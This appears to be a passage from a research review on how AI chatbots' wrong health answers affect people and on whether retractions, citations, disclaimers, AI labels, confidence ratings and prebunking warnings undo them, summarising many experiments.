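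Noticing the AI's mistakes was not enough either. In the second experiment, 58% of the people who had used the AI said they had noticed errors in its advice, and in the third, 80.7% of all participants did. Scores in the second experiment also varied widely, which suggests that some people followed nearly every wrong label while others followed none.

The experiments don't test a correction. Vicente and Matute removed the AI without telling participants that some of its labels had been wrong or which samples it had mislabeled. This resembles Google's removal of its summaries about liver tests. Participants told that "the system misread samples with slightly more light cells" might have stopped making the error at once, especially since the right answer was visible on the screen.

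Two explanations fit the results. People may have learned the AI's faulty rule, or they may have stopped looking carefully while it was on and needed time to start again. The equal samples favour the first explanation, since an inattentive person has no reason to lean towards the AI's category, but both may have contributed.

Later replications have found the same pattern. Vicente, Matute and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning systems as mentors in human learning*, repeated the second experiment with 86 medical students, who might have taken a diagnosis more seriously. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran it again and warned some groups, which reduced the errors. The table includes only unwarned participants. The last column gives the share of the AI's effect that remained after the AI was removed, calculated as the gap between the AI and no-AI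 groups after removal divided by the gap before.

| Experiment | Errors with AI (without AI) | Errors after removal (never had AI) | Share of effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second experiment | 35% (6%) | 18% (5%) | 0.45 |
| 2023, third experiment | 37% (7%) | 33% | about 0.87 |
| 2025, medical students | 35% (1%) | 26% (1%) | 0.74 |
| 2026, first experiment | 29% | 19% | no comparison group |
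| 2026, second experiment, AI wrongly said "positive" | 35% | 31% | no comparison group |
| 2026, second experiment, AI wrongly said "negative" | 24% | 24% | no comparison group |

The 0.87 figure is rough because the comparison group was using the AI by the second half of that experiment, so the calculation uses the group's earlier error rate of 7%. The other two shares are also imprecise because the unassisted phase of those experiments included only five of the critical samples. Still, between about half and nearly all of the effect lasted until the experiments ended, which was a matter of minutes.

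All of these replications use the same task and share at least one researcher, but a different group found a similar effect. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, people judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, and then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in about 33% of the cases where the AI disagreed, and interacting with the AI increased their own bias.

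A wrong answer to a health question could have a weaker or stronger effect than the error in this task. The students saw the same error ten times, whereas the woman may ask about her supplement only once. But unlike the students, she can't check the answer by looking at it. If she takes the chatbot's answer to mean that herbal products are generally safe with blood thinners, she may apply that rule to the next product without asking anyone.

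### What corrections do to intentions and spending

Research on health misinformation in general gives some idea of whether corrections change more than beliefs. Their effects beyond belief are weakest for vaccines. In the ten-country study of COVID-19 vaccine claims, for example, fact-checks improved beliefs but did not detectably change intentions.

Two earlier American experiments also found that corrections reduced false beliefs about vaccines without raising intentions to vaccinate. In *Effective Messages in Vaccine Promotion*, Nyhan, Reifler and colleagues (2014) gave 1,759 parents one of several messages about the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Refuting the claim that it causes autism made parents less likely to believe the claim, but no message made them more likely to say they would vaccinate a future child. The refutation lowered this intention among parents with the least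 favourable attitudes to vaccines. In *Does correcting myths about the flu vaccine work?*, Nyhan and Reifler (2015) found that a correction reduced the belief that the vaccine can give people flu, but also reduced the intention to have it among people who were very worried about side effects. Later studies have mostly failed to find such backfire effects, so it is safer to conclude that the corrections did not raise intentions than that they regularly lower them.

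One possible reason is that the myth wasn't what kept these people from vaccinating. Someone who distrusts vaccines in general can give up one argument against them and keep the others. The effect of a chatbot's error about a supplement may be easier to reverse, because the woman had no settled opinion before she asked and took the supplement mainly because of the chatbot's answer.

Experiments on useless treatments are closer to her case, and their results are more encouraging. MacFarlane, Tay and colleagues (2021), in *Refuting Spurious COVID-19 Treatment Claims Reduces Demand and Misinformation Sharing*, asked 678 people how much they would pay for an unproven treatment. A cautious refutation, based on the kind that health authorities use, lowered the amount by 18%, and a fuller one that followed psychologists' advice on debunking lowered it by 25%. The fuller refutation reduced people's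 willingness to like or share the false claim by 55%, compared with 29% for the cautious one.

Those payments were hypothetical, but an earlier experiment involved actual bids. In *Reducing demand for ineffective health remedies*, MacFarlane, Hurlstone and Ecker (2018) auctioned multivitamins to 245 people, who had a financial reason to bid what the product was worth to them. One group read a basic refutation of the vitamins' benefits. Another also saw how many people reported a benefit from the vitamins and from a placebo, with an explanation for the result. The second group bid 23% less than the first. A better explanation can therefore change spending, but the experiment compared two corrections and didn't measure how much of an error's effect either one removed.

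Corrective advertising for drugs is probably the nearest existing practice to a company telling its users that an earlier health claim was wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration can ask a drug company to run an advertisement correcting a misleading one. In *Correction of misleading information in prescription drug television advertising*, Aikin, Southwell and colleagues (2017) tested such corrections on 6,454 overweight or obese American adults, who all watched a television advertisement for an invented weight-loss drug that exaggerated its benefits and left out important risks. Corrective advertisements changed what people thought of the drug's benefits and risks and weakened their intention to consider it or find out more. Whether the correction looked like the original advertisement made little difference. The delay between the two also mattered little for most outcomes, partly because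 the misleading advertisement's influence was fading anyway.

The table sets the effects on belief beside the effects on intention or spending.

| Experiment | Belief | Intention or spending |
|---|---|---|
| Porter and colleagues, COVID-19 vaccines | 0.16 points more accurate out of 4 | No detectable change in intention |
| Nyhan and colleagues (2014), childhood vaccine | Less belief in the autism claim | No increase in intention, and a fall among the most hostile parents |
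| Nyhan and Reifler (2015), flu vaccine | Less belief that the vaccine gives people flu | Lower intention among people worried about side effects |
| MacFarlane and colleagues (2021), COVID-19 treatment | Main measures were demand and sharing | Hypothetical payment 18% or 25% lower |
| MacFarlane and colleagues (2018), multivitamins | Main measure was payment | Auction bids 23% lower than after a basic refutation |
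| Aikin and colleagues, weight-loss drug | Changed views of benefits and risks | Weaker intention to consider the drug |

The two groups of studies involve different actions. Getting vaccinated requires an appointment and an injection, while paying less for a useless pill requires only restraint. Someone whose belief changes slightly can also bid a little less for a pill, but a yes-or-no choice changes only when the person's belief crosses a threshold. The woman with the supplement has to stop taking something, so her correction should be easier to act on than a vaccine message. But unlike her, none of the people in these experiments had taken the treatment for a week and slept better.

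No experiment appears to have measured a real health choice after someone corrected an AI's error. Sen and Lee measured belief in health myths, and Spearing and colleagues measured agreement with an economic theory. Chen and colleagues measured real choices but neither planted an error nor corrected one. The physicians in Pakistan made diagnoses on paper, and the participants in Vicente and Matute's experiments stopped receiving the AI's help without learning that it had been wrong.

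Such an experiment would not have to endanger anyone. A chatbot could overstate the benefits of an ordinary multivitamin to two of three randomly assigned groups and correct itself to one of them, and then everyone could bid real money for a bottle. Comparing the three groups would give a reversal fraction for spending as well as belief, and the researchers could correct the other misled group as soon as the auction ended. For dangerous errors, a hospital like the one in Sichuan could give every affected patient one of several corrections and check its records to see who stopped taking the drug. That design could show which correction worked better, but without an uncorrected group it would give no reversal fraction.

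## Citations, disclaimers and general warnings

Unlike corrections, source links, notices that AI can make mistakes, labels on AI-written text and confidence ratings leave users to work out which answers are wrong. For any of these signals to undo a wrong answer, users have to notice the signal, doubt the answer, check it, find the truth and change their minds. If half of the users who reached each step completed it, only about 3% would complete all five.

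| Signal | What the woman with the supplement learns from it | What she still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | Some of the chatbot's answers are wrong | Suspect this one, check it and find the truth |
| AI label | A machine wrote the text | Decide whether that matters, then do all of the above |
| Citation | Where to look | Doubt the answer enough to look, and spot the conflict |
| Low-confidence rating | This answer may be wrong | Check it and find the truth |
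| Correction | This answer was wrong | Believe the correction and remember it |

### Whether the sources support the answer

A citation can lead readers to the truth only if the source exists and contains it. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested seven language models on 800 common medical questions. Their software, SourceCheckup, splits each answer into statements and uses another model to judge whether the cited sources support them. Describing an earlier version of the work, Stanford HAI, a Stanford University institute, reports that the judging model agreed with the consensus of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

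Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources, and some sources contradicted the answer. Even when GPT-4o searched the web before answering, about 30% of its statements were not supported by the sources it cited, and nearly half of its answers had at least one such statement.

Newer models still cite sources that don't exist, at least on some subjects. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information* found that between 18.2% and 50.0% of ChatGPT-5.2's references on rosacea, a common skin condition, were fabricated, as were between 10.0% and 58.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions. But *Examining Artificial Intelligence Chatbots' Responses in Providing Human Papillomavirus Vaccine Information* found no fabricated links, although some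 links to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had stopped working.

A statement can be true without support from its source, or dangerous despite it. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, suggests asking whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim and whether it suits the user's situation. The woman's chatbot could cite a real page saying that healthy adults tolerate the supplement well. That page would pass the first two tests but fail the third, because she is on a blood thinner.

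Omissions, the most common kind of severe error, are even harder to catch by checking citations, because a missing warning has no citation beside it. A reader would have to read the whole source page to find a warning that nothing in the answer led them to expect.

### How often people check

People open few of the links they get. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own, and some received answers with one or five citations. Holding the mouse over a citation showed its web address. People checked the citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any (9.8%). In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), people opened at least one link for 22% to 28% of the answers, depending on the type of answer. In both experiments, about four in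 ten of the people who received citations ever checked one.

These figures come from paid participants answering questions that mattered little to them, so they may not match what worried patients do. People's own reports suggest more checking. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, and about 95% said they verified its answers at least some of the time. Both findings can be true, because someone who checks one answer in ten checks some of the time.

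It matters whether people check the health answers that are wrong. *The Decision to Verify* gives the best evidence on this, though its questions were about general knowledge, not health. A browser extension recorded which pages 199 people visited while they answered six questions with a chatbot's help. The chatbot got three of them wrong. It always linked to its sources, and a button on the page opened a web search.

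Whether people checked the chatbot's answers depended mostly on personal habit. Of the 199 people, 82 visited websites other than AI tools for all six questions and 63 did so for none. They were about as likely to check when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. The chatbot's links accounted for about 1% of the non-AI pages they visited.

People who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check. After adjusting for other differences, a person one standard deviation higher in trust had about 30% lower odds of answering correctly when the chatbot was wrong, and about 70% higher odds when it was right. The researchers measured trust after the questions, so some people may have rated chatbots lower because they had just caught one making mistakes. The odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot used warm language and emojis.

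Visiting more non-AI websites did not make people more accurate. That may be because the researchers built the questions around facts on which search results mislead. A common drug interaction should be easier to look up. But *The Decision to Verify* describes an earlier experiment, run by Kim and others in 2024, in which people answering medical questions with an AI system checked less and were less accurate than people without one, though they could consult other sources.

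### What sources do to a wrong answer

The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows what good links can achieve. They asked 308 American adults eight difficult questions, each with two possible answers, and gave them responses from Theta, a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. The responses varied in whether they included an explanation and three links. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were mostly accurate.

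| What Theta gave | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Agreed when Theta was right | Confidence in own final answer when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 78.2% | 67.2% | 4.92 |
| Answer and links | 68.2% | 73.4% | 5.43 |
| Answer and explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 5.47 |
| Answer, explanation and links | 76.9% | 79.9% | 5.61 |

Links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points when the answer came without an explanation and by about 6 when it came with one. The second figure is closer to ordinary use, because chatbots nearly always explain their answers. Links also made people more confident in their final answers, including when Theta was wrong. That increase is an average over people who accepted the error and people who rejected it, so some of the extra confidence was justified.

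The experiment had no group working without Theta, so the share of the error's effect that the links removed can only be roughly estimated. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right. If the pilot participants worked without AI, more than 50% of people would have been wrong anyway, and the links removed at least 35% of the error's effect without an explanation (10.0/28.2) and at least 18% with one (5.9/32.8). However, the pilot used different people from the experiment.

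When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link to an accurate source gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who were offered links but opened none and 19.5% for people who had no links. Those who opened a link and still answered wrongly may have opened the wrong one of the three, missed the relevant passage or trusted Theta over the page. Links did some good even when people didn't open them, but the experiment can't show why.

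Contradictions within an answer reduced agreement with wrong answers about as much as links did, and readers can notice a contradiction without opening a source. One of Theta's answers, for example, was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves and 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the estimate is rough.

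Showing readers the evidence may therefore work better than linking to it. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations opened a small window showing the steps behind a claim about data. People rated wrong claims as less accurate when they had these citations than when they had the underlying computer code or no explanation. The task was data analysis, where the evidence is a calculation. A health chatbot would have to quote the sentence it relied on, and the woman would have to notice that the sentence was about healthy adults.

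People who don't check a citation may take its presence as evidence. Ding and colleagues found that people trusted answers with citations more, and that one citation raised trust as much as five. Participants who received citations picked at random from other people's questions trusted the answers less than those who received relevant citations, but more than those who received none. The chatbot hadn't relied on even the relevant citations, which the software found by searching Google for the text of the finished answer. People also reported less trust in answers whose citations they had checked, although the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or doubt made them check.

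The links in Kim and colleagues' study reduced reliance on errors partly because the linked pages were accurate. If SourceCheckup's results are typical, many real health answers come with links that don't address the claim. Those links would make a wrong answer more credible without correcting it, even for readers who opened them.

### A citation for the correction

An unopened link makes an answer more believable even when the answer is wrong, and only users who open the link can discover that the source conflicts with it. The same effect should make a retraction more believable, and users who open its link get a reason to accept the correction that doesn't depend on the chatbot's word. None of these experiments tested links in retractions, so this is an inference from how links affect trust in ordinary answers.

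The inference is strongest for users who open the link. If the woman reads a real warning from a drug regulator, her belief that the combination is safe should fall much further than it would after a retraction with no source. A link she never opens should not have this extra effect, because a chatbot can produce one for a false retraction as easily as for a true one.

A fabricated reference could also lead someone to reject a correct retraction. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research on patient information, warns that invented references mislead patients who try to verify what they have read. If the woman looks for the study cited in the retraction and finds that it doesn't exist, she could reasonably go back to believing the initial answer.

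### Disclaimers

Disclaimers in AI medical answers had almost disappeared by 2025. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked models from five companies 500 patient questions, three times each. They counted as disclaimers only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or that its answer could not replace professional advice.

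| Year of the models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Two of the four 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included a disclaimer. Across all years, disclaimers were most common in answers about symptoms (14.1%) and mental health (12.6%) and rarest in answers about drug safety and interactions (2.5%). Even GPT-3.5 Turbo, which added a disclaimer to 80.7% of its mental health answers, did so for only 0.3% of drug questions.

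Users may see a smaller decline in disclaimers than Sharma and colleagues found. They did not count advice to see a doctor, which many answers contain. They also tested the models through developer interfaces, so they would have missed any notice that an app always shows on screen, as ChatGPT's does. On medical images, the more accurate models included fewer disclaimers, so part of the decline coincided with better answers.

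There is little evidence that the missing disclaimers would have prevented mistakes. ChatGPT's own notice had no detectable effect on readers of the misleading economics article. The notice appears beside both right and wrong answers, so someone who was 90% sure of an answer should still be 90% sure after reading it.

A disclaimer could still inform a user who believed that chatbots don't make mistakes, but few regular users seem to believe that. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% said they had received inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. Lessons on how AI goes wrong, given before people read an answer, might do more than a one-sentence disclaimer.

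Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers that adapt to the seriousness of the question. These would be more informative than a uniform notice, because a warning that appeared mainly on drug questions would at least draw attention to them. But it would also appear on the many drug questions that the chatbot answers correctly.

### Labels that name AI as the author

An AI label tells people that a machine wrote a text. It adds nothing within a chat, because the user already knows, but a wrong health answer can also be shared outside the chat. The woman might paste the chatbot's reply into a message to her friend, or someone might post it online.

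In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument about a public policy, such as importing prescription drugs or paying college athletes. The argument was labelled as written by an expert AI model, labelled as written by a human expert, or left unlabelled. The arguments moved people's support by 9.74 percentage points on average. The labels made no detectable difference to that shift, to how accurate people thought the argument was, or to whether they would share it. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that more than 90% of the participants believed the label, so the result doesn't come from people ignoring it. However, older people reacted more negatively to the AI label than to the human one.

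The experiment is weaker evidence against labels than it seems. The label called the model an expert, which could have worked as a recommendation. The researchers had also corrected factual errors in the arguments, so readers had no particular reason to resist them. The result shows that knowing AI wrote a text doesn't make people discount it, but not whether a label helps them reject false claims.

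In a separate experiment in China, AI labels had the opposite of their intended effect on false health claims. In 2024, 433 people rated eight posts about food safety and disease prevention, half of them false, which GPT-4 had written in the style of the social network Weibo. Some posts carried a red notice that the content was AI-generated. The notice raised the credibility of false posts by about 0.7 points on a five-point scale and lowered that of true posts by about 0.2. This may be because people associate machines with objectivity, which would make a false post that sounds factual more credible.

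That result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The study used only four false posts, and the researchers chose ones that people in a pretest found unconvincing, so the posts' credibility ratings had more room to rise than to fall. On the food posts, the notice raised the credibility of false claims less among people with negative views of AI.

Other findings on labels conflict. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a research survey, describes an experiment in which people disliked vaccine messages labelled as coming from AI. In another experiment it describes, labelling advice this way made its source seem less competent but didn't change people's intention to follow it. *Disclosure Dilemma* tested health messages and found that people learned less from a message when told early that AI had written it, while telling them later did more damage to the source's credibility.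 These messages were meant to inform people, so a label that discourages attention can do harm when the AI is right.

### Ratings of a particular answer

Unlike a disclaimer, a confidence rating applies to one answer, so it could separate right answers from wrong ones. Warren and colleagues tested several such ratings on 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong version of the labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 milligrams twice a day instead of 100. Both versions ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional.

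Some answers carried a high or low confidence rating, shown as a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a phrase, while others had source icons or no signal. People found it hard to recognise the errors on their own. Those who saw a confidence rating scored right answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. The confidence rating made almost exactly the same difference, as they gave high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62. People were more sceptical of the medical answers, but no better at telling the right dose from the wrong one.

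The researchers gave high and low ratings to right and wrong answers alike, so the ratings could not have improved people's judgement in this experiment. Even if a company could put the low rating only on wrong answers, the gain would probably be small, judging by the gap of 0.15 points. Precise hedging helped more in the experiment described earlier, but the benefit was detectable only when researchers who knew which statements were wrong chose where to hedge.

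People also interpret confidence ratings differently. In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or matched the source. One thought that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work. Someone who believes that has less reason to check a dose rated "85%" than one with no rating.

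Later in the experiment, the researchers told everyone whether the chatbot's answer had been right and what the correct answer was. Among people who had seen a confidence rating, trust in the chatbot fell by an average of 1.42 points out of 5 if the answer had been wrong, and the differences between the types of signal disappeared. Trust fell more after a wrong answer marked as confident than after one marked as doubtful. Warren and colleagues didn't ask people again which dose they believed was right, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the false belief an explicit verdict removes.

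## Warning people before they read a wrong answer

Prebunking, or inoculation, aims to prepare people for a wrong answer before they see it. The consensus statement by van der Linden and colleagues divides an inoculation into a warning that something may mislead you and a refutation of the misleading claim. The idea dates from the early 1960s. *Conversational Inoculation to Enhance Resistance to Misinformation* (Szabó, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the psychologist William McGuire gave people weak arguments against something they believed. These people later resisted a strong attack on the belief better than people who had read only arguments in its favour, much as a vaccine prepares the body for a virus.

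There are three kinds of prebunking, and each would give the woman with the sleep supplement something different.

| Kind | What she might read before asking the chatbot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| About a claim | "You may hear that this supplement is safe with your blood thinner. It isn't, because it strengthens the drug." | Someone has to predict the error |
| About a technique | "Be careful when a health claim relies on fear or fake experts." | An honest mistake may use no such technique |
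| About a source | "Chatbots can invent evidence and miss drug interactions." | It also casts doubt on the chatbot's right answers |

Any of these warnings can be passive, where people read or watch a refutation, or active, where they work one out themselves. McGuire's method protected beliefs people already held. But the woman has no view on the interaction before she asks, so only the warning about the claim would give her a correct belief to defend.

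Lessons about manipulation techniques have the best evidence outside the laboratory. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (Van der Linden, 2026) describes a campaign that showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to 375,597 Instagram users in Britain. In a quiz answered by 806 people, those who had received the video were 21 percentage points better at spotting manipulation in a headline, and the effect lasted five months. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment in which 854 women read false claims about breast cancer screening, some after learning five common features of misinformation. The lesson reduced the damage the claims did to their attitudes and intentions.

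Neither experiment involved a chatbot's mistake. A calm, detailed statement that two products are safe together contains no emotional manipulation to spot, so a lesson about AI as a source seems more relevant to her case.

### Lessons about AI error

*Active Inoculation Against AI-Generated Misinformation* tested lessons on how AI-generated information can mislead. In the study, 400 people read either a neutral article or a misleading AI-written one about the dangers of nanoparticles in sunscreen. Before the misleading article, one group read an explanation of how AI-generated information can mislead, another read the explanation and did an educational activity, and a third received no lesson.

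The article changed people's beliefs about sunscreen. Both lessons reduced this effect and lowered trust in AI-generated information generally. The active lesson did more than the passive one, but neither removed the effect.

The passive lesson's success may be consistent with the results of Spearing and colleagues, whose similar passages did not detectably protect readers of an economics article. In their second experiment, the passage reduced the article's effect by 0.25 standard deviations (p = 0.071). With about 100 people in each group, an experiment would detect a true effect of that size only about four times in ten, so one experiment could easily detect a small effect while another narrowly missed statistical significance.

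The topic may also matter. Spearing and colleagues suggest that doubting a source helps most when people know a moderate amount about the topic. People who know nothing can't find the flaws in an argument, and experts can reject a flawed argument whoever wrote it. Most adults have used sunscreen and heard advice to wear it, so a reader who doubts the article can rely on what they already know. Few people know enough about tax policy to do the same. If this explanation is right, a passive lesson would do little for the woman, who knows almost nothing about how supplements affect her drug.

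The lesson's wording could matter too. Spearing and colleagues' first passage had almost no effect on reasoning (about 0.07 standard deviations), whereas their longer one warned of the kind of invented evidence in the article.

Spearing and colleagues offer another possible reason why their passages did not protect readers. People tend to overestimate their ability to notice misinformation and think other people need the lesson more, so readers may not have thought the warning applied to them. The researchers also proposed testing whether a lesson works better when people experience an AI system making mistakes. The sunscreen experiment supports an active approach, but it doesn't show whether people learned from seeing errors, practising or spending longer on the subject.

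### A warning about a biased diagnostic aid

A shorter warning can sometimes work when people can check the answer. Vicente and Matute tested this in 2026 experiments with invented tissue samples. An AI system repeatedly mislabelled one type of sample, and people kept making the same mistake after the AI was gone. The warning appeared once, after the practice samples and before the AI's first recommendation.

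In the first experiment, 175 students learned that the AI system offered recommendations to help doctors. One group also read that "20% of the recommendations made by the AI are wrong", and another read that 80% were correct. In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that AI could reduce human error, and half of them also read that AI systems are not infallible and can be biased. The third experiment repeated the general warning with 243 people and added a group that worked without AI.

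The table shows the error rates on the type of sample that the AI system mislabelled.

| Experiment and warning | With AI: unwarned | With AI: warned | After AI: unwarned | After AI: warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "20% wrong" | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| 1, "80% correct" | 29% | 20% | 19% | 13% |
| 2, general warning, AI wrongly said "positive" | 35% | 15% | 31% | 14% |
| 2, general warning, AI wrongly said "negative" | 24% | 19% | 24% | 13% |
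| 3, general warning | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

The first two experiments suggest a warning can prevent about half of the errors. In the first, however, the difference between the "20% wrong" group and the unwarned group was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI phase, and the two wordings did not differ reliably.

The third experiment is the most informative because it has a baseline group that never had AI help. That group made errors on 4% of these samples in the first phase and 6% in the second. Compared with this baseline, the warning removed only about a tenth of the AI system's effect on errors while the system was on (3 of 31 percentage points), and about half after it was switched off (9 of 18).

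Vicente and Matute emphasise that, by the final phase, warned people no longer differed significantly from people who had worked alone. But the figures were 15% for warned people and 6% for those who had worked alone, and the difference lost significance only after a correction for the large number of comparisons. Without that correction, the p-value would have been about 0.04. The warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly in that phase either. The general warning probably helps somewhat, but the experiment doesn't show that it protects people fully.

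The warning also had no detectable effect on how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In the third experiment, people who had used AI still tended to put these samples in the category the AI had wrongly favoured, whether or not they had read the warning.

Knowing how often the AI system was wrong did not help much by itself. In the first experiment, the unwarned students gave the most accurate estimate of its error rate (22%, when the true figure was 17%), but they still followed its wrong labels most often. A warning at the start may work by making people look at each sample before they accept the label.

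That would explain why a one-sentence warning could help here while ChatGPT's disclaimer did nothing for readers of the economics article. The right answer was visible in the tissue samples, but the woman can't see a drug interaction, so a warning would have to tell her where to check as well as that the chatbot can be wrong.

### Practising with a chatbot

A chatbot can also give the lesson. Szabó and colleagues built one named Forty, which pretended to hold a misconception and led people to refute it. They recruited 65 people and analysed data from 61. Everyone covered four topics (exercise and mental health, binge drinking, dental hygiene, and protecting nature), with a different kind of preparation for each: talking to Forty, reading an essay supporting the truth, writing refutations of four misconceptions, or no preparation. They then read a persuasive false essay. They rated their certainty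 in a true claim on a 15-point scale before the preparation, after it and after the false essay.

On average, the false essay lowered certainty by 2.18 points without preparation, 1.80 after reading, 1.62 after writing and 0.50 after talking to the chatbot Forty, so the chatbot prevented about three-quarters of the loss. *AI chatbot shows promise in combating health misinformation*, the University of Oulu's announcement of the study, says that the chatbot worked better than reading or writing.

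The paper's statistics are much less clear. The overall test found no significant difference between the four conditions (p = 0.09). Talking to Forty did better than no preparation in a direct comparison, but its advantage over reading and writing was significant only after the researchers adjusted for how much the essay had moved each person without preparation. In a model that allowed for differences between people and topics, talking to Forty prevented an estimated 0.32 points of the 1.72-point loss caused by the essay, or about 19%, which could easily be due to chance. The same model gave a slightly larger estimate for reading, at 0.45 points.

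The reported averages also don't add up. Certainty rose by 0.24 points during the chatbot lesson and fell by 0.50 after the false essay, which should leave a net loss of 0.26, but the paper reports 1.35. The researchers removed outliers before the analysis, and removing different people from each comparison could explain the mismatch. If so, the most impressive figure depends on who was left out.

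Even a clear success would leave a practical problem. Forty prepared people for misconceptions that the researchers knew the false essay would use, then showed them the essay immediately afterwards. A company that knew which wrong answer its chatbot was about to give could simply correct the answer. This kind of lesson makes more sense for common myths that a chatbot might repeat, such as the idea that anything herbal is harmless.

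*Generative AI and health misinformation*, a paper on health communication, notes that there are still few direct trials of AI-written inoculation messages in health.

### The average benefit and its cost

A 2026 review by the International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific consortium, pooled experiments on AI-generated misinformation and ways to counter it. The review covers 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants, according to the Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures*. Giving people information before they saw the misinformation was the most consistent countermeasure, while the effects of labels varied widely.

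*A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* (Valenzuela and Herasimenka, 2026), written on the Panel's behalf, reports that short explanations of how AI produces content, reminders that it makes errors and prompts to think about accuracy reduced the perceived credibility of misinformation by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. The effect of Spearing and colleagues' longer passage, 0.25, is within this range.

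The share of an error's effect that this would remove depends on how large the effect is. The article in Spearing and colleagues' second experiment moved people by about 0.85 standard deviations. For an error that strong, the Panel's range corresponds to a reversal fraction of roughly 0.2 to 0.5. This is only a guide, because the Panel's figures measure how credible people found the misinformation, not how they reasoned afterwards. Valenzuela and Herasimenka add that most of the experiments took place in the United States and Western Europe, and that most tested fixed passages of text, which seem to persuade people less than conversations do.

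Lower belief in false statements also doesn't show that a warning is useful, because people may have become more doubtful about everything. This happened in *Echoes of Doubt*, an experiment by Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues (2025). In November 2023, they divided 897 Canadian adults into three groups. One watched a two-minute video showing how AI tools could produce a fake news story about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes, another watched a video about making AI art, and the third watched nothing. Everyone then judged whether eight news items, half of them real, described events that had happened.

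The video about fake news raised the odds that people would call an item fake by 16%, whether the item was real or false. People in every group could barely tell real news from false, and the video did not make them better at it. It gave viewers a reason to doubt the news but no advice on how to recognise a fake. Many said afterwards that they no longer knew what to believe.

When a chatbot is usually right, a warning that makes people doubt all its answers equally mostly leads them to reject right ones. Suppose people would have accepted 100 answers, 5 of them wrong, and a warning leads them to reject a tenth, regardless of accuracy. On average, they would avoid half a wrong answer and lose 9.5 right ones.

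People who are warned may also avoid the source. Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, found that inoculation against dubious experts put people off those experts' messages but did not neutralise the misinformation. Someone who avoided a health chatbot after a warning would miss its good advice, and might still believe its next error if she went back.

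A warning doesn't have to make people doubt true claims as well. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, analysed 214,646 fact-checked claims to find the persuasion strategies most common in misinformation. They then taught these strategies to some of 749 American adults and reminded them that a persuasive style doesn't make a claim false. Participants rated their belief in 20 claims, including false ones written by AI, on a scale from 1 to 7. Average belief in the true claims was between 5.08 and 5.09 with every kind of briefing and with none.

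However, the briefing did little to improve people's judgement overall. The gap between their ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than without a briefing, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was 0.42 points wider on unfamiliar topics and hardly wider on familiar ones. When people explained their ratings of false claims, only 4.1% of the explanations mentioned a strategy they had learned.

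The benefit of warnings on unfamiliar topics sounds promising for health questions, but it probably depends on the false claims using fear, conspiracy theories or appeals to authority. A chatbot answer that misses a drug interaction may be written in the same style as a correct one.

### Boosters

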